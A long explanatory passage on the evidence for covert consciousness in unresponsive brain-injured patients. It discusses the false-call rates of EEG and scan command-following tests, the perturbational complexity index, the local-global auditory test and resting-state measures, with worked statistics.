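Claassen and colleagues (2019) could also check their results against who recovered. They used standard EEG to look for responses to hand-movement instructions in 104 unresponsive patients, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center. These patients were in intensive care with recent brain injuries, whereas the 2011 patients had already settled into a vegetative state. Sixteen of the 104 (15%) showed a response on EEG, typically within days of the injury.

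| | Brain response to commands | No brain response |
|---|---|---|
| Followed commands at the bedside before discharge | 8 of 16 (50%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
| Could manage alone for up to eight hours at 12 months | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The difference at 12 months is large, though with only 16 responders its size is very uncertain. Muscle noise alone would not easily explain it. Doctors could use such a test to help judge a patient's prospects even if they were unsure what the patient was experiencing.

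Recovery is weaker evidence that a patient was aware during the test. A less damaged brain is more likely both to process speech and to heal, so the two could go together even in patients who were unaware during the test. A negative result would also be a poor reason to give up on anyone, since 12 of the 19 patients who were doing well after a year had shown no response.

### Thirteen sessions instead of one

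Awareness in these patients can come and go, which is a reason to test them many times. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Du Bois, Korik, Hodge and colleagues (2026) tested 42 patients and two healthy men in up to 13 sessions each, in hospitals, care homes and private homes. Eleven of the patients had locked-in syndrome, so the researchers could see how the method performed in people known to be aware.

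In the first two sessions, participants imagined two different movements, such as lifting a weight with the right arm or the left, in blocks adapted from Cruse's design. Those who passed went on to about four sessions of training with feedback. Noise or music in their headphones moved toward one ear or the other depending on which movement the classifier detected. In the last phase, they answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one movement for "yes" and the other for "no". A relative or carer had recorded the questions, and each run had 48 of them. One question was whether the patient had a certain name, asked once with the right name and once with a wrong one.

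| Diagnosis | Started | Passed the first phase | Reached the questions | Runs with accuracy above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 14 | 8 | 6 | 138 of 293 (47%) |
| Minimally conscious state | 17 | 13 | 12 | 211 of 472 (45%) |
| Locked-in syndrome | 11 | 10 | 10 | 299 of 433 (69%) |

The locked-in patients did best, as they should if the method measures deliberate control. Surprisingly, 8 of 14 vegetative patients passed, well over twice the share that even the higher estimates of covert awareness would predict. Some of them may well have been aware, but the pass mark was also lenient.

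Patients could pass by scoring above 70%. Du Bois and colleagues justified that threshold with the binomial limit for 90 trials, although the trials came in six blocks. Six blocks can be labelled in only ten distinct ways, so no single run could have reached the 5% significance level under the permutation test that Goldfine and colleagues used.

Patients could also pass by scoring higher after the cue than before it. The software tried up to 84 combinations of settings and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy after the cue. It then compared the peak accuracy in the 6.6 seconds after the cue with the peak in the one second before it. A longer period is more likely to contain a high peak, even if the patient is doing nothing. Du Bois and colleagues also checked accuracy against 100 random relabellings of the trials, but patients did not have to pass that check to advance.

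These criticisms follow from the published method. Du Bois and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They left the block-design runs out of one comparison because slow drift might have inflated the scores. They did not record muscle activity separately, and they consider muscle contamination unlikely in people with such severe motor impairment. That judgment seems too confident given what Goldfine and colleagues found in vegetative patients.

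The question runs are better evidence because "yes" and "no" questions came in random order. In an exploratory analysis, decoding was 76 to 78% accurate for the vegetative and minimally conscious patients and over 80% accurate for the locked-in patients. The same analysis gave 54 to 65.5% when applied to the interval before the answer, which is a fairer baseline than 50%.

But the patients may not have been answering. Their brains could respond differently to their own name, or any true statement about them, than to a false one, without any decision to reply. Since "yes" always went with the same movement, the classifier could have learned this difference rather than the difference between the movements. Du Bois and colleagues plan to vary the pairing. Vegetative patients did better on the questions than in training. The researchers suspect that a familiar voice engaged them, but an automatic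 response to true and false statements could also explain the better results.

### Steering a tone

In the tests by Cruse and Claassen, patients got no feedback on whether their attempts had worked. A closed-loop system turns the brain signal into a sound while the patient is still trying, so the patient can hear the effect and adjust.

Claassen's group has now tried this in intensive care. Unresponsive patients tried to raise and lower the frequency of a beeping tone through EEG electrodes on the scalp (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*, 2026). The study appeared in the journal *Brain* (Healthcare in Europe, *BCI could help comatose patients communicate*, 2026). Of the 41 patients who tried, about one in three succeeded. These patients were considerably more likely to recover later, the same pattern as in 2019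 (Lenz, *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, 2026).

At a true 5% false-call rate, 41 unaware patients would produce about two successes, far fewer than the 13 or 14 that "one in three" implies. Whether a 5% threshold gives a 5% rate depends on the chance controls, as it did in 2011. A drifting signal can push a tone upward for minutes at a time, so the target has to switch between high and low in an unpredictable order. Hearing the tone also changes the EEG that controls it, so this feedback might move the tone partly without the patient's effort. Researchers could test for this by playing a patient the tone from somebody else's session and checking whether the EEG still appears to reach the target.

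With those controls, steering a tone would be better evidence than a single command-following test. The patient has to reach a target, notice when the tone is going the wrong way, correct it, and then do the opposite when the target changes, so each switch tests the patient again. Repeated success over several days is hard to explain by drift or by a brief reaction to a word. Goldfine and colleagues noted that people who operate a device by EEG can confirm that it did what they wanted, and a bad classifier only makes the device work less well, whereas a bad classifier used for diagnosis can mislead doctors and families.

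Patients could also use this kind of control to communicate. One completely locked-in patient, who could not even move his eyes reliably, had electrodes implanted in his motor cortex and learned to hold a tone high for "yes" and low for "no". He selected letters this way at about 5 bits a minute, according to *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025). That rate is equivalent to five perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers a minute, whereas Owen's scanner method took about five minutes per answer. The 2025 study itself tried a similar approach with scalp electrodes in a patient with no voluntary muscle movement.

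The Columbia patients controlled a tone but have not yet used it to answer questions, and Claassen calls the system "only a first step". Its intended use is clear from *BAsIC*, a Columbia pilot project that aims to let intensive-care patients report pain, hunger and thirst. The safeguards would be much the same as for Scott Routley in the scanner. The patient would first answer questions with known answers, and the team would sometimes swap the meanings of the high and low tones.

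With a bedside system, staff could check a patient's answer by acting on it and asking again, which is hard to do with rare scanner visits. If a patient reported pain before a dose of painkiller and no pain an hour later, on several days, that would be stronger evidence than Routley's "no" on its own. Many painkillers also make people drowsy, so the team would need a deliberate "no" and not just a loss of control over the tone.

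## How often command-following tests are wrong

A command-following test can miss a patient who is doing the task or report a response in a patient who is doing nothing. There is no independent way to check whether an unresponsive patient is doing the task, so researchers have estimated the rate of missed responses by testing patients who visibly follow commands, and the rate of false positives from recordings made when nobody gave a command.

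### Results from six centres

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results that six centres collected between 2006 and 2023. All 353 patients had a bedside examination with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and at least one command-following test within seven days of it. The tasks differed between centres and included imagining tennis and opening and closing a hand. In each of six to eight rounds, staff repeated the commands for 15 to 30 seconds and then paused, according to Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*.

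The table gives the share of patients who responded on a scan, on EEG, or on either if they had both.

| Tests the patient had | No visible response to commands | Visible response to commands |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

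The 25% is the share of all 241 patients who responded, though it is often quoted as the share of vegetative patients who are covertly aware. Of the 241, 101 were minimally conscious and had shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded.

The 38% is more surprising, because these 112 patients had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, yet the tests detected no response in 69 of them. When the centres tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, they detected a response in 70 to 100%. Nicholas Schiff, one of the study's leaders, has done the task in a scanner and told Scientific American that "it's hard".

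Edlow, Chatelle and colleagues (2017), in *Early detection of consciousness in patients with acute severe traumatic brain injury*, saw the same pattern in intensive care. They asked people to imagine squeezing their right hand, and detected this in 69 to 75% of 16 healthy volunteers, depending on whether they used a scan or EEG. Among patients who had shown at the bedside that they understood language, the figure was 33 to 43%. Speech and music, which require no effort from the listener, produced a detectable response in 63 to 80% of the same patients. Many of these patients could therefore hear and process sound, but either failed the imagery task or did it without the analysis detecting it.

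Patients in the six-centre study who had both tests were much more likely to count as positive, partly because they had two chances. If the scan and EEG rates in the first column (18% and 13%) applied to everyone and the two results were unrelated, about 29% would pass at least one test. In fact 46% did, so the patients who had both tests probably also differed from the rest, or attended centres with different methods. The share of unresponsive patients who tested positive ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

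### When the scan and the EEG disagree

Bodien and colleagues measured agreement between the tests with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a scan and an EEG test are each positive for 30 of 100 patients. Even if the results are unrelated, they will agree for about 58 patients (9 positive on both and 49 negative on both). If they agree for 59, kappa is 0.01 (0.59 − 0.58) divided by 0.42 (1 − 0.58), or about 0.02.

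In the six-centre study, scan and EEG results agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.02 to 0.04). Each test agreed slightly better with the bedside diagnosis (kappa 0.09 to 0.15).

Such low values are worrying, but they do not show which kind of error is responsible. Kappa would be about zero if every patient could follow commands and each test missed some of them at random, or if no patient could and every positive result was a false positive that occurred by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things.

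Smaller studies show the same disagreement in individual patients. In *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness*, one man whose bedside score put him among patients who can follow commands showed no significant activity on the scan but a clear response on EEG. Another patient, whom examiners had found vegetative in 21 assessments over two years, responded on both. In *Characterization of EEG signals revealing covert cognition in the injured brain*, Curley, Forgacs and colleagues (2018) found EEG evidence of command-following in 21 of 28 patients with severe brain injury. Only nine of those 21 also responded on the scan.

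EEG may have detected 12 patients whom the scanner missed, but some of those 12 could be false positives. All 15 healthy volunteers passed, but this doesn't show how often the test gives false positives, because a test that called everybody positive would have produced the same result.

### Running the analysis when nobody gave a command

*Covert Consciousness* (Young, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) proposes standards for validating these tests. One proposal is a "ghost response check", in which researchers run the analysis on recordings made without any task.

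In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) tested 11 published EEG analyses, ten of which look for command-following. They started with recordings from 974 hospital patients, made for purposes such as epilepsy monitoring. They marked each analysis's command times on a stretch of recording, then ran the analysis as if someone had spoken the commands. After fixing all their rules, they repeated the procedure on recordings from 730 new patients. They also ran it on recordings from 544 patients who were in a coma about 24 hours after a cardiac arrest.

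Seven of the ten command-following analyses did reasonably well, with positive results for 0 to 6.9% of the hospital patients and 0 to 5.2% of the new patients. These included the classifier behind Claassen's 2019 results in intensive care, with 6.9% and 3.4%, and Cruse's 2011 classifier, the subject of the dispute over blocks of trials. Cruse's classifier had a false-positive rate of about 2% in new recordings, which is low but above the 0.5% implied by its stated threshold. This does not show that the 2011 result was correct, because the recordings came from other patients. Gorenshtein and colleagues also used whichever option gave the fewest positive results where a publication left a choice open.

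The other three had much higher rates. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues published the first in 2011. It compares the strength of the EEG at each frequency during commands and during rest, and it produced the 21 positives in the 2018 study. The second is the rule Du Bois and colleagues used to decide which patients went on to training with feedback. The third, which Christoph Guger and colleagues published in 2018, looks for the brain's response to touches that the patient is supposed to be counting.

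| Analysis | Hospital patients | New hospital patients | Coma after cardiac arrest | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Du Bois 2026 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% | 38.4% |
| Guger 2018 | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

White noise is a random signal that does not come from a brain. Under the Du Bois rule, 29 of 83 comatose patients with suppressed EEG (almost no activity) also tested positive.

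All three analyses could also detect real responses, so the high rates don't come from reimplementations that failed to work. Guger's rule, for example, was positive in 36 of 38 sessions in which volunteers counted touches on a fingertip.

### What produced the false calls

When the 2019 study came out, Claassen had warned that artifacts can be mistaken for brain activation if a test is poorly designed or its analysis is misapplied (reported by Columbia University Irving Medical Center). These three analyses went wrong mainly in their statistics, each in a different way.

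Goldfine's test underestimates the uncertainty in its results. For each command, the software makes several estimates of signal strength from the same few seconds of EEG. It then removes one estimate at a time and checks how much the result changes, a procedure called the jackknife. Removing one of several near-duplicates changes very little, so the result looks more certain than it is. When Gorenshtein and colleagues removed whole commands instead, the variance was typically 3.9 times what it would be if the estimates were independent, which makes the margin of error about twice as wide. This underestimate does not occur with white noise, because the strength of white noise does not drift the way a real EEG's does. Goldfine's group later found a very similar mistake in Cruse's paper, which counted related trials as separate evidence.

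The Du Bois rule searches too widely, as its published description suggested. It tries many settings and covers a longer period after the cue than before it. It made more false calls on white noise than on real EEG, so it can make them without any brain activity. However, the rule only controlled entry to training, and Du Bois and colleagues did not base their case on it alone. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required a patient's result to beat random relabellings of the trials, the false-call rate fell to about 2% in hospital patients and 1% in coma patients.

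Guger's threshold is lenient. The program makes ten attempts to identify which of eight possible stimuli the person was attending to, and an accuracy above 23% counts as a pass, so three correct out of ten is enough. If the attempts were independent, random guessing would produce at least three correct answers about 12% of the time, which is close to the rate in every column of the table.

### Seven runs instead of one

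Repeating a test helps patients whose alertness fluctuates, but it also raises the chance of a false positive. Among 639 patients who each had seven runs in which no command was given, 14% were positive on one run under Guger's rule, and 63% were positive on at least one of the seven. Seven independent runs at 14% would give about 65%, so each extra run added nearly as much risk of a false positive as an independent run would.

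The six-centre study has a similar problem. Bodien and colleagues used each patient's best result from the first day of testing with a given method, and could not determine how many worse results this left out. *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a review of 94 studies by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, found that studies reported more covert awareness when they used more EEG sessions per patient, and less when they used stricter rules. Real fluctuations and accumulated false positives would both produce more positive results with more sessions, and the review's figures cannot separate them.

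Setting a stricter threshold for each run can keep the chance of any false call across the series at 5%, but it can also greatly reduce sensitivity. With thresholds set for five runs, a single run detected 95 to 100% of genuine sessions with Goldfine's statistic, but only 2 to 30% with the other two. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-call rate.

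### A corrected test and its limits

Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected Goldfine's test by leaving out whole commands in the jackknife, and chose this change before trying it on new patients. The false-call rate fell from 22.9% to 0.8% in the new hospital patients and from 11.5% to 2.4% in coma patients. The corrected test still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, down from 98%.

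The test did badly at distinguishing two kinds of imagery. It was positive in 4% of 47 patients with a recent stroke who imagined moving the left or the right hand. It may therefore detect that someone is engaged in a task but not which movement they are imagining. Engagement on request would still be good evidence of awareness, but a difference in brain activity between hearing a command and resting in silence is easier to explain without awareness.

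Randomizing the trial order also kept false calls to 3.6 to 6% in the hospital patients. But detection of simulated responses fell by 17 to 57 percentage points for Goldfine's test, and the study did not check whether patients could cope with constantly changing instructions.

These rates apply to the analyses as Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt them. They worked from publications and public code, without review by the original researchers, and did not have the commercial software for Guger's method. They also made a second version of two analyses from the publications alone. On the same recordings, one version of the Du Bois rule was positive 96% of the time and the other 26.5%, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.02). Most of that gap came from whether the classifier could train on trials from the same block as its test trials, which the publication does not mention.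 Depending on the version, between one and four of the ten analyses had rates significantly above 5%. The exact 22% figure for Du Bois therefore deserves little weight, but the disagreement matters because a laboratory following the published description could end up with either version.

A recording made without commands shows how often the analysis mistakes ordinary fluctuations for a response, but not how often an unaware patient's brain reacts automatically to the words of a real command. Such automatic reactions were the critics' main worry about Owen's first patient. *From detection to decision*, a 2026 review, notes that task-related activity can occur even when people have not fully understood the instructions. A test therefore needs a low false-call rate without commands to be trusted, but that alone is not enough.

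Developers could run a stricter version of this control on an emulation by restarting it from the same saved state with the command, without it, and with a sentence that contains the same words but no instruction. This proposal is an inference from the clinical method. Restarting from the same state would remove drift between trials, but an automatic reaction to an instruction could still look like obedience.

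### What the true rate might be

With estimates of both errors, simple arithmetic can turn the share of positive tests into an estimate of how many patients can really follow commands. The positives consist of able patients whom the test detects and unable patients whom it calls positive by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-call rate

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-call rate) / (sensitivity − false-call rate)

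The table uses the 25% from the six-centre study as the observed rate and the 38% among visible command-followers as the sensitivity. It shows the result for false-call rates of zero, the conventional 5%, and the 23% from Goldfine's uncorrected test.

| False-call rate | Estimated true rate | Able patients among the 241 | Able patients missed | False calls among the 60 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
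| 0% | 66% | 159 | 99 | 0 |
| 5% | 61% | 146 | 91 | 5 |
| 23% | 13% | 32 | 20 | 48 |

If false positives are rare, most of the patients could follow commands, and the tests missed most of those who could. If the false-positive rate is 23%, four out of five positive results would be wrong.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the study pooled scans with several kinds of EEG analysis, and no single false-call rate applies to all of them. Some of its centres compared signal strengths, as Goldfine's test does, but a false-call rate of 23% is too high for the study as a whole. Only 13% of the unresponsive patients who had EEG alone were positive, and the share of positives cannot be lower than the false-call rate if a test is at least as likely to call an able patient positive as an unable one. The centre that found only 2% positive must have had a very low false-call rate. But patients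 who had both tests had two chances of a false call, so if each test had a false-call rate of 5%, their combined rate would be nearly 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests detect covert command-followers as often as they detect patients who visibly follow commands. Patients with no visible response may have worse injuries and find the task harder, in which case the true rate would be higher than the table shows. But some may have a mostly intact mind and damaged motor pathways, and perform more like healthy volunteers, which would make the true rate lower. With a sensitivity of 75% and a false-call rate of 5%, it would be 29% instead of 61%.

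Sampling error matters too, particularly when the false-call rate is high. With 241 patients, an observed 25% is compatible with anything from about 20 to 30%. If the false-call rate is 5%, this alone means the estimated share of patients who can follow commands could be anywhere from 45 to 76%. If the rate is 23%, the estimate ranges from below zero, which is impossible, to 47%. Even a precise estimate would leave out patients who cannot follow commands but may still be aware.

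### Whether later recovery confirms a positive result

Recovery is an indirect check on these tests, because positive results that were pure noise would not predict who gets better. In Claassen's 2019 study, the odds of a good recovery were 4.6 times as high among responders, though HealthDay (2019) gives a wide interval of 1.2 to 17.1. In a later study by the same group, 27 of 193 patients (14%) responded on EEG. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive Patients* reports that 41% of the responders recovered within a year, compared with 10% of the others. The EEG result predicted recovery better than age, the cause of the injury or its initial severity.

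This is good evidence that many of the positives reflected something real about the patient, but a fair number could still be false. At the false-positive rates that Gorenshtein and colleagues measured for Claassen's classifier, 193 patients who could not follow commands would produce about 7 to 13 positives, so up to half of the 27 could be false. False positives unrelated to prognosis would also weaken the observed link with recovery. If nine of the 27 were false and those patients recovered at the same 10% rate as the other patients, the recovery rate among the genuine responders would be about 56%.

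Smaller studies are less clear. Edlow and colleagues found no association between early responses and six-month outcome in their 16 patients, although five of the six with covert responses, including responses to speech or music alone, recovered beyond a confused state. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* used light to measure blood oxygen in the cortex and found a response in 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. Those 8 had 3.1 times the odds of the other patients of following commands within a week, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.7 to 15.8, so the result is also consistent with no effect. Both studies are too small to be strong evidence against the Columbia results.

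A larger problem is that false positives might themselves predict recovery. Goldfine's uncorrected test produced more false positives when the strength of an artificial EEG signal fluctuated more, and it gave positive results for twice as many ordinary hospital patients as comatose patients. In a group with injuries of varying severity, such a test could pick out the healthier brains even if no one gave a command. Claassen's classifier may not behave this way, but the recovery data cannot rule it out.

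Researchers could test whether the link between the classifier's results and recovery depends on patients following commands by running the classifier on EEG recorded from the same patients before the first command. If those results predicted recovery a year later just as well, the link would be no evidence that anyone had followed a command.

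## Measures of consciousness that need no cooperation

Command-following tests miss aware patients who cannot do the task, so researchers have also looked for measures that don't require the patient to do anything. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, such measures bypass the senses and muscles and directly test how well parts of the brain communicate.

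### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) derives it from the idea that a conscious experience is both integrated and differentiated. Integrated means that the experience cannot be split into independent parts, and differentiated means that it differs in specific ways from a huge number of other possible experiences. If that is right, the effects of a pulse on a conscious brain should spread widely and differ from place to place.

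The measurement has six steps:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in the cortex beneath it and makes neurons there fire. The team repeats this 150 to 250 times.
2. Sixty electrodes record the EEG for 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Averaging the recordings removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with the pulse.
3. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the signals came from, and a statistical test picks out the places and moments at which the pulse had a significant effect.
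4. The software turns the result into a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if there was significant activity and 0 if there was not.
5. A compression algorithm called Lempel-Ziv counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the grid.
6. The software divides this count by the count expected for a random grid of the same size with the same share of ones.

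The last two steps give the formula:

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of cells, and H is the source entropy, which depends on the share of ones, p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 when half the cells are ones and approaches 0 as either digit becomes rare. A grid of mostly zeros compresses easily for that reason alone, and dividing by H corrects for this.

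A short string shows how the counting works. The algorithm reads from the left and repeatedly cuts off the shortest piece that has not already occurred starting further left. It cuts the string 0011010011110010 into six pieces:

0 · 01 · 10 · 100 · 111 · 10010

The second digit is another 0, which has already occurred, so the algorithm adds the next digit and gets 01, which is new. The last piece is five digits long because its first four digits, 1001, have already occurred, starting at the sixth digit. The string 0101010101010101 also contains eight ones, but it has only three pieces: 0, 1 and everything after that, since each later digit repeats the one two places before it.

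Both strings have 16 digits and an H of 1, so the formula gives 6 × 4 / 16 = 1.5 for the irregular one and 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75 for the regular one. These values are too high to compare with a patient's, because the formula is scaled to give 1 for a very long random string and overstates the complexity of short ones. An alternating string of 100,000 digits would still have only three pieces, so its value would be about 0.0005.

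The calculation needs only a disturbance and a record of what followed. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* applies a variant of it to simulated brains.

### Setting the threshold

Results from one of Casali's volunteers show why the complexity of the brain's response is more informative than its size. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse activated a series of areas at different times, and the PCI was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep activated much of the cortex, but many regions stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds. Because this activity was repetitive, the PCI was still only 0.23.

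The table gives the range of values that Casali found in 32 healthy volunteers and 20 patients.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia or deep sedation (propofol, xenon, midazolam) | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
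| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The waking values do not overlap with those from deep sleep and anaesthesia. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and reported a dream on waking. But the gap between vegetative and minimally conscious patients is tiny (0.31 against 0.32), and each group had only six people.

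*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a much larger group to set a threshold before testing patients. The 150 people in this group, some healthy and some with brain injuries, could all say whether they were or had been conscious. The conscious states included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people do not respond but may later describe experiences. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error.

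Casarotto and colleagues then applied this threshold to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7% (95% interval about 83 to 99%). The command-following tests in the six-centre study were far less sensitive, missing most of the patients who could visibly follow commands. Nine of 43 vegetative patients also scored above the threshold, and Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show.

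The perfect score in the calibration group is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the threshold that best separated those same people. The threshold also equals the highest value in Casali's 42 sessions with unconscious volunteers. If those sessions were independent, a new one of the same kind would exceed it about one time in 43. At that rate, one of the 43 vegetative patients would be above the threshold by chance. Researchers test several sites on the head and keep the highest value, so the number could rise to about four if each patient had four independent chances. Nine patients were above the threshold, which is clearly more than that. But the estimate comes from healthy brains, and nobody knows how often an injured brain produces a complex response without any consciousness.

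### Replications and damaged brains

In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in Moscow with the same threshold. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients (92%) and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above it. The two analysts did not know the diagnoses, but one of them was Casarotto, so the replication was not fully independent. Six months later, one of the four vegetative patients above the threshold had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth patient's outcome was unknown.

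The newest work extends the method to intensive care. In *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026) used it on one critically ill patient who had seemed vegetative on bedside examination and other tests. They report that it may detect signs of consciousness that those tests miss. The case shows that the measurement is feasible amid the equipment of an intensive care unit, but one patient is too few to show how often it is right. Massachusetts General Hospital is running a larger study, *Using Brain Measurements to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*. According to the trial record, updated in May 2025, the hospital plans to enrol 120 intensive-care patients and compare their results with their condition six months later.

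Other recent studies show that a low value can have causes besides unconsciousness. Cecconi, Liuzzi and colleagues (2026) used a faster variant of the index on 25 people with early multiple sclerosis and 20 healthy people. The patients had significantly lower values, which were associated with smaller volumes of brain tissue. Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Method Can Evaluate Consciousness in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the same variant also gives reduced values in people with Alzheimer's disease. People with early multiple sclerosis are plainly conscious, so the index partly measures the condition of the brain's wiring.

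The pulse can also fail to produce any response, particularly if the coil is over damaged cortex. When the share of ones in the grid is so small that chance could explain it, the software sets the PCI to 0. This happened in 13 of Casarotto's 43 vegetative patients. A zero may mean that the cortex has stopped working or that the team could not reach a part that still works. Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one site in half their patients, partly because the patients became tired, which they say may have made some values too low.

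### Noticing that a pattern has changed

The local-global test, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses sounds instead of a magnetic pulse. *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works. The patient hears groups of five short sounds through headphones while electrodes record the EEG. In some blocks, 80% of the groups are five identical sounds (AAAAA) and 20% end with a different one (AAAAB). In other blocks, AAAAB is the common group and AAAAA the rare one.

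When the fifth sound in a group differs from the first four, it breaks a local rule, and the auditory cortex responds quickly even if the person is not paying attention. A rare group breaks a global rule, which the listener can learn only by keeping track of the groups over many seconds. When the rare group is AAAAA, all five sounds are the same, so a response to its rarity cannot be a simple reaction to a new sound. Healthy people produce this global response, a late wave of activity across much of the brain called the P3b, only when they are paying attention and are aware that the pattern has been broken.

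In the 2009 study, three of four minimally conscious patients showed the global response, and none of four vegetative patients did. A larger study in 2011 found the response in two patients diagnosed as vegetative, and both showed clear signs of consciousness at the bedside within three or four days. This is encouraging, but it is only two patients, and both may have been recovering anyway.

The test misses many aware patients, because those who are deaf, drowsy or not attending to the sounds will not show the response. It requires attention but not an understanding of language, so it only partly avoids the weakness of command-following tests. Good recordings are also difficult to make. Faugeras and colleagues discarded 33 of 100 because the signal was too poor.

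Researchers also dispute whether the global response requires consciousness. Tzovara, Simonin and colleagues (2015) challenged the claim that it does by looking for the response in 24 patients in a coma after their brains were deprived of oxygen. *Illuminating consciousness* notes that researchers have described the P300, the family of brain waves that includes the P3b, as a false positive, including in coma patients. Another objection is that the P3b may reflect what people do with an experience, such as counting the rare groups, rather than the experience itself. *Hypnotic Induction of Deafness to Elementary Sounds* offers some evidence against this, because a volunteer who was listening without counting lost the P3b when hypnotised to be deaf. But that was one person, and listening attentively may itself involve noting each rare group.

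### Measuring the brain at rest

The simplest measures require no stimulus. In one type of PET scan, doctors inject a slightly radioactive form of glucose and measure how much of it each part of the brain takes up, which shows how active that part's metabolism is. Resting EEG measures use features such as how strong different rhythms are, how irregular the signal is, and how closely signals from different electrodes are related.

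In *Multimodal multicentre investigation of diagnostic and prognostic markers in disorders of consciousness* (2026), Manasova, Belloli and colleagues used several such measures from patients in Paris to train programs to distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients. The German and Italian columns show how the programs scored on patients elsewhere. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5.

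| Measure | Patients in Paris | Diagnosis, Paris | Diagnosis, Germany | Diagnosis, Italy | Predicting improvement, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose metabolism (PET) | 53 | 0.73 | – | – | 0.50 |
| EEG during the local-global test | 290 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Resting EEG | 120 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Resting functional MRI | 44 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

None of these measures is accurate enough to decide an individual case. Resting EEG did no better than guessing in Germany, and resting functional MRI did slightly worse than guessing in Italy, though with only 12 patients. PET scored highest in Paris, but its score varied widely between splits of the data (standard deviation 0.13), so its lead over EEG may be due to chance. PET and resting EEG also failed to predict who would improve. Combining several measures helped.

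Scoring the PCI results in the same way, and counting every vegetative patient above the threshold as an error, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.87 for Casarotto's figures and 0.78 for Sinitsyn's. The patients differed, so the comparison is rough, but it favours PCI. Sinitsyn and colleagues also compared PCI with a specialist's reading of the resting EEG in the same patients. Two minimally conscious patients had severely abnormal resting EEGs but PCI values above the threshold.

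All of these scores measure agreement with the bedside diagnosis, so a perfect detector of covert awareness would lose points for every aware patient the examiner had missed.

### The isolated forearm

The isolated forearm technique, which dates from the 1970s, tests whether patients who lie still under anaesthesia are unconscious. During many operations, the anaesthetist gives one drug that is supposed to remove consciousness and another that paralyses the muscles. To use the technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the paralysing drug, so that the drug cannot reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

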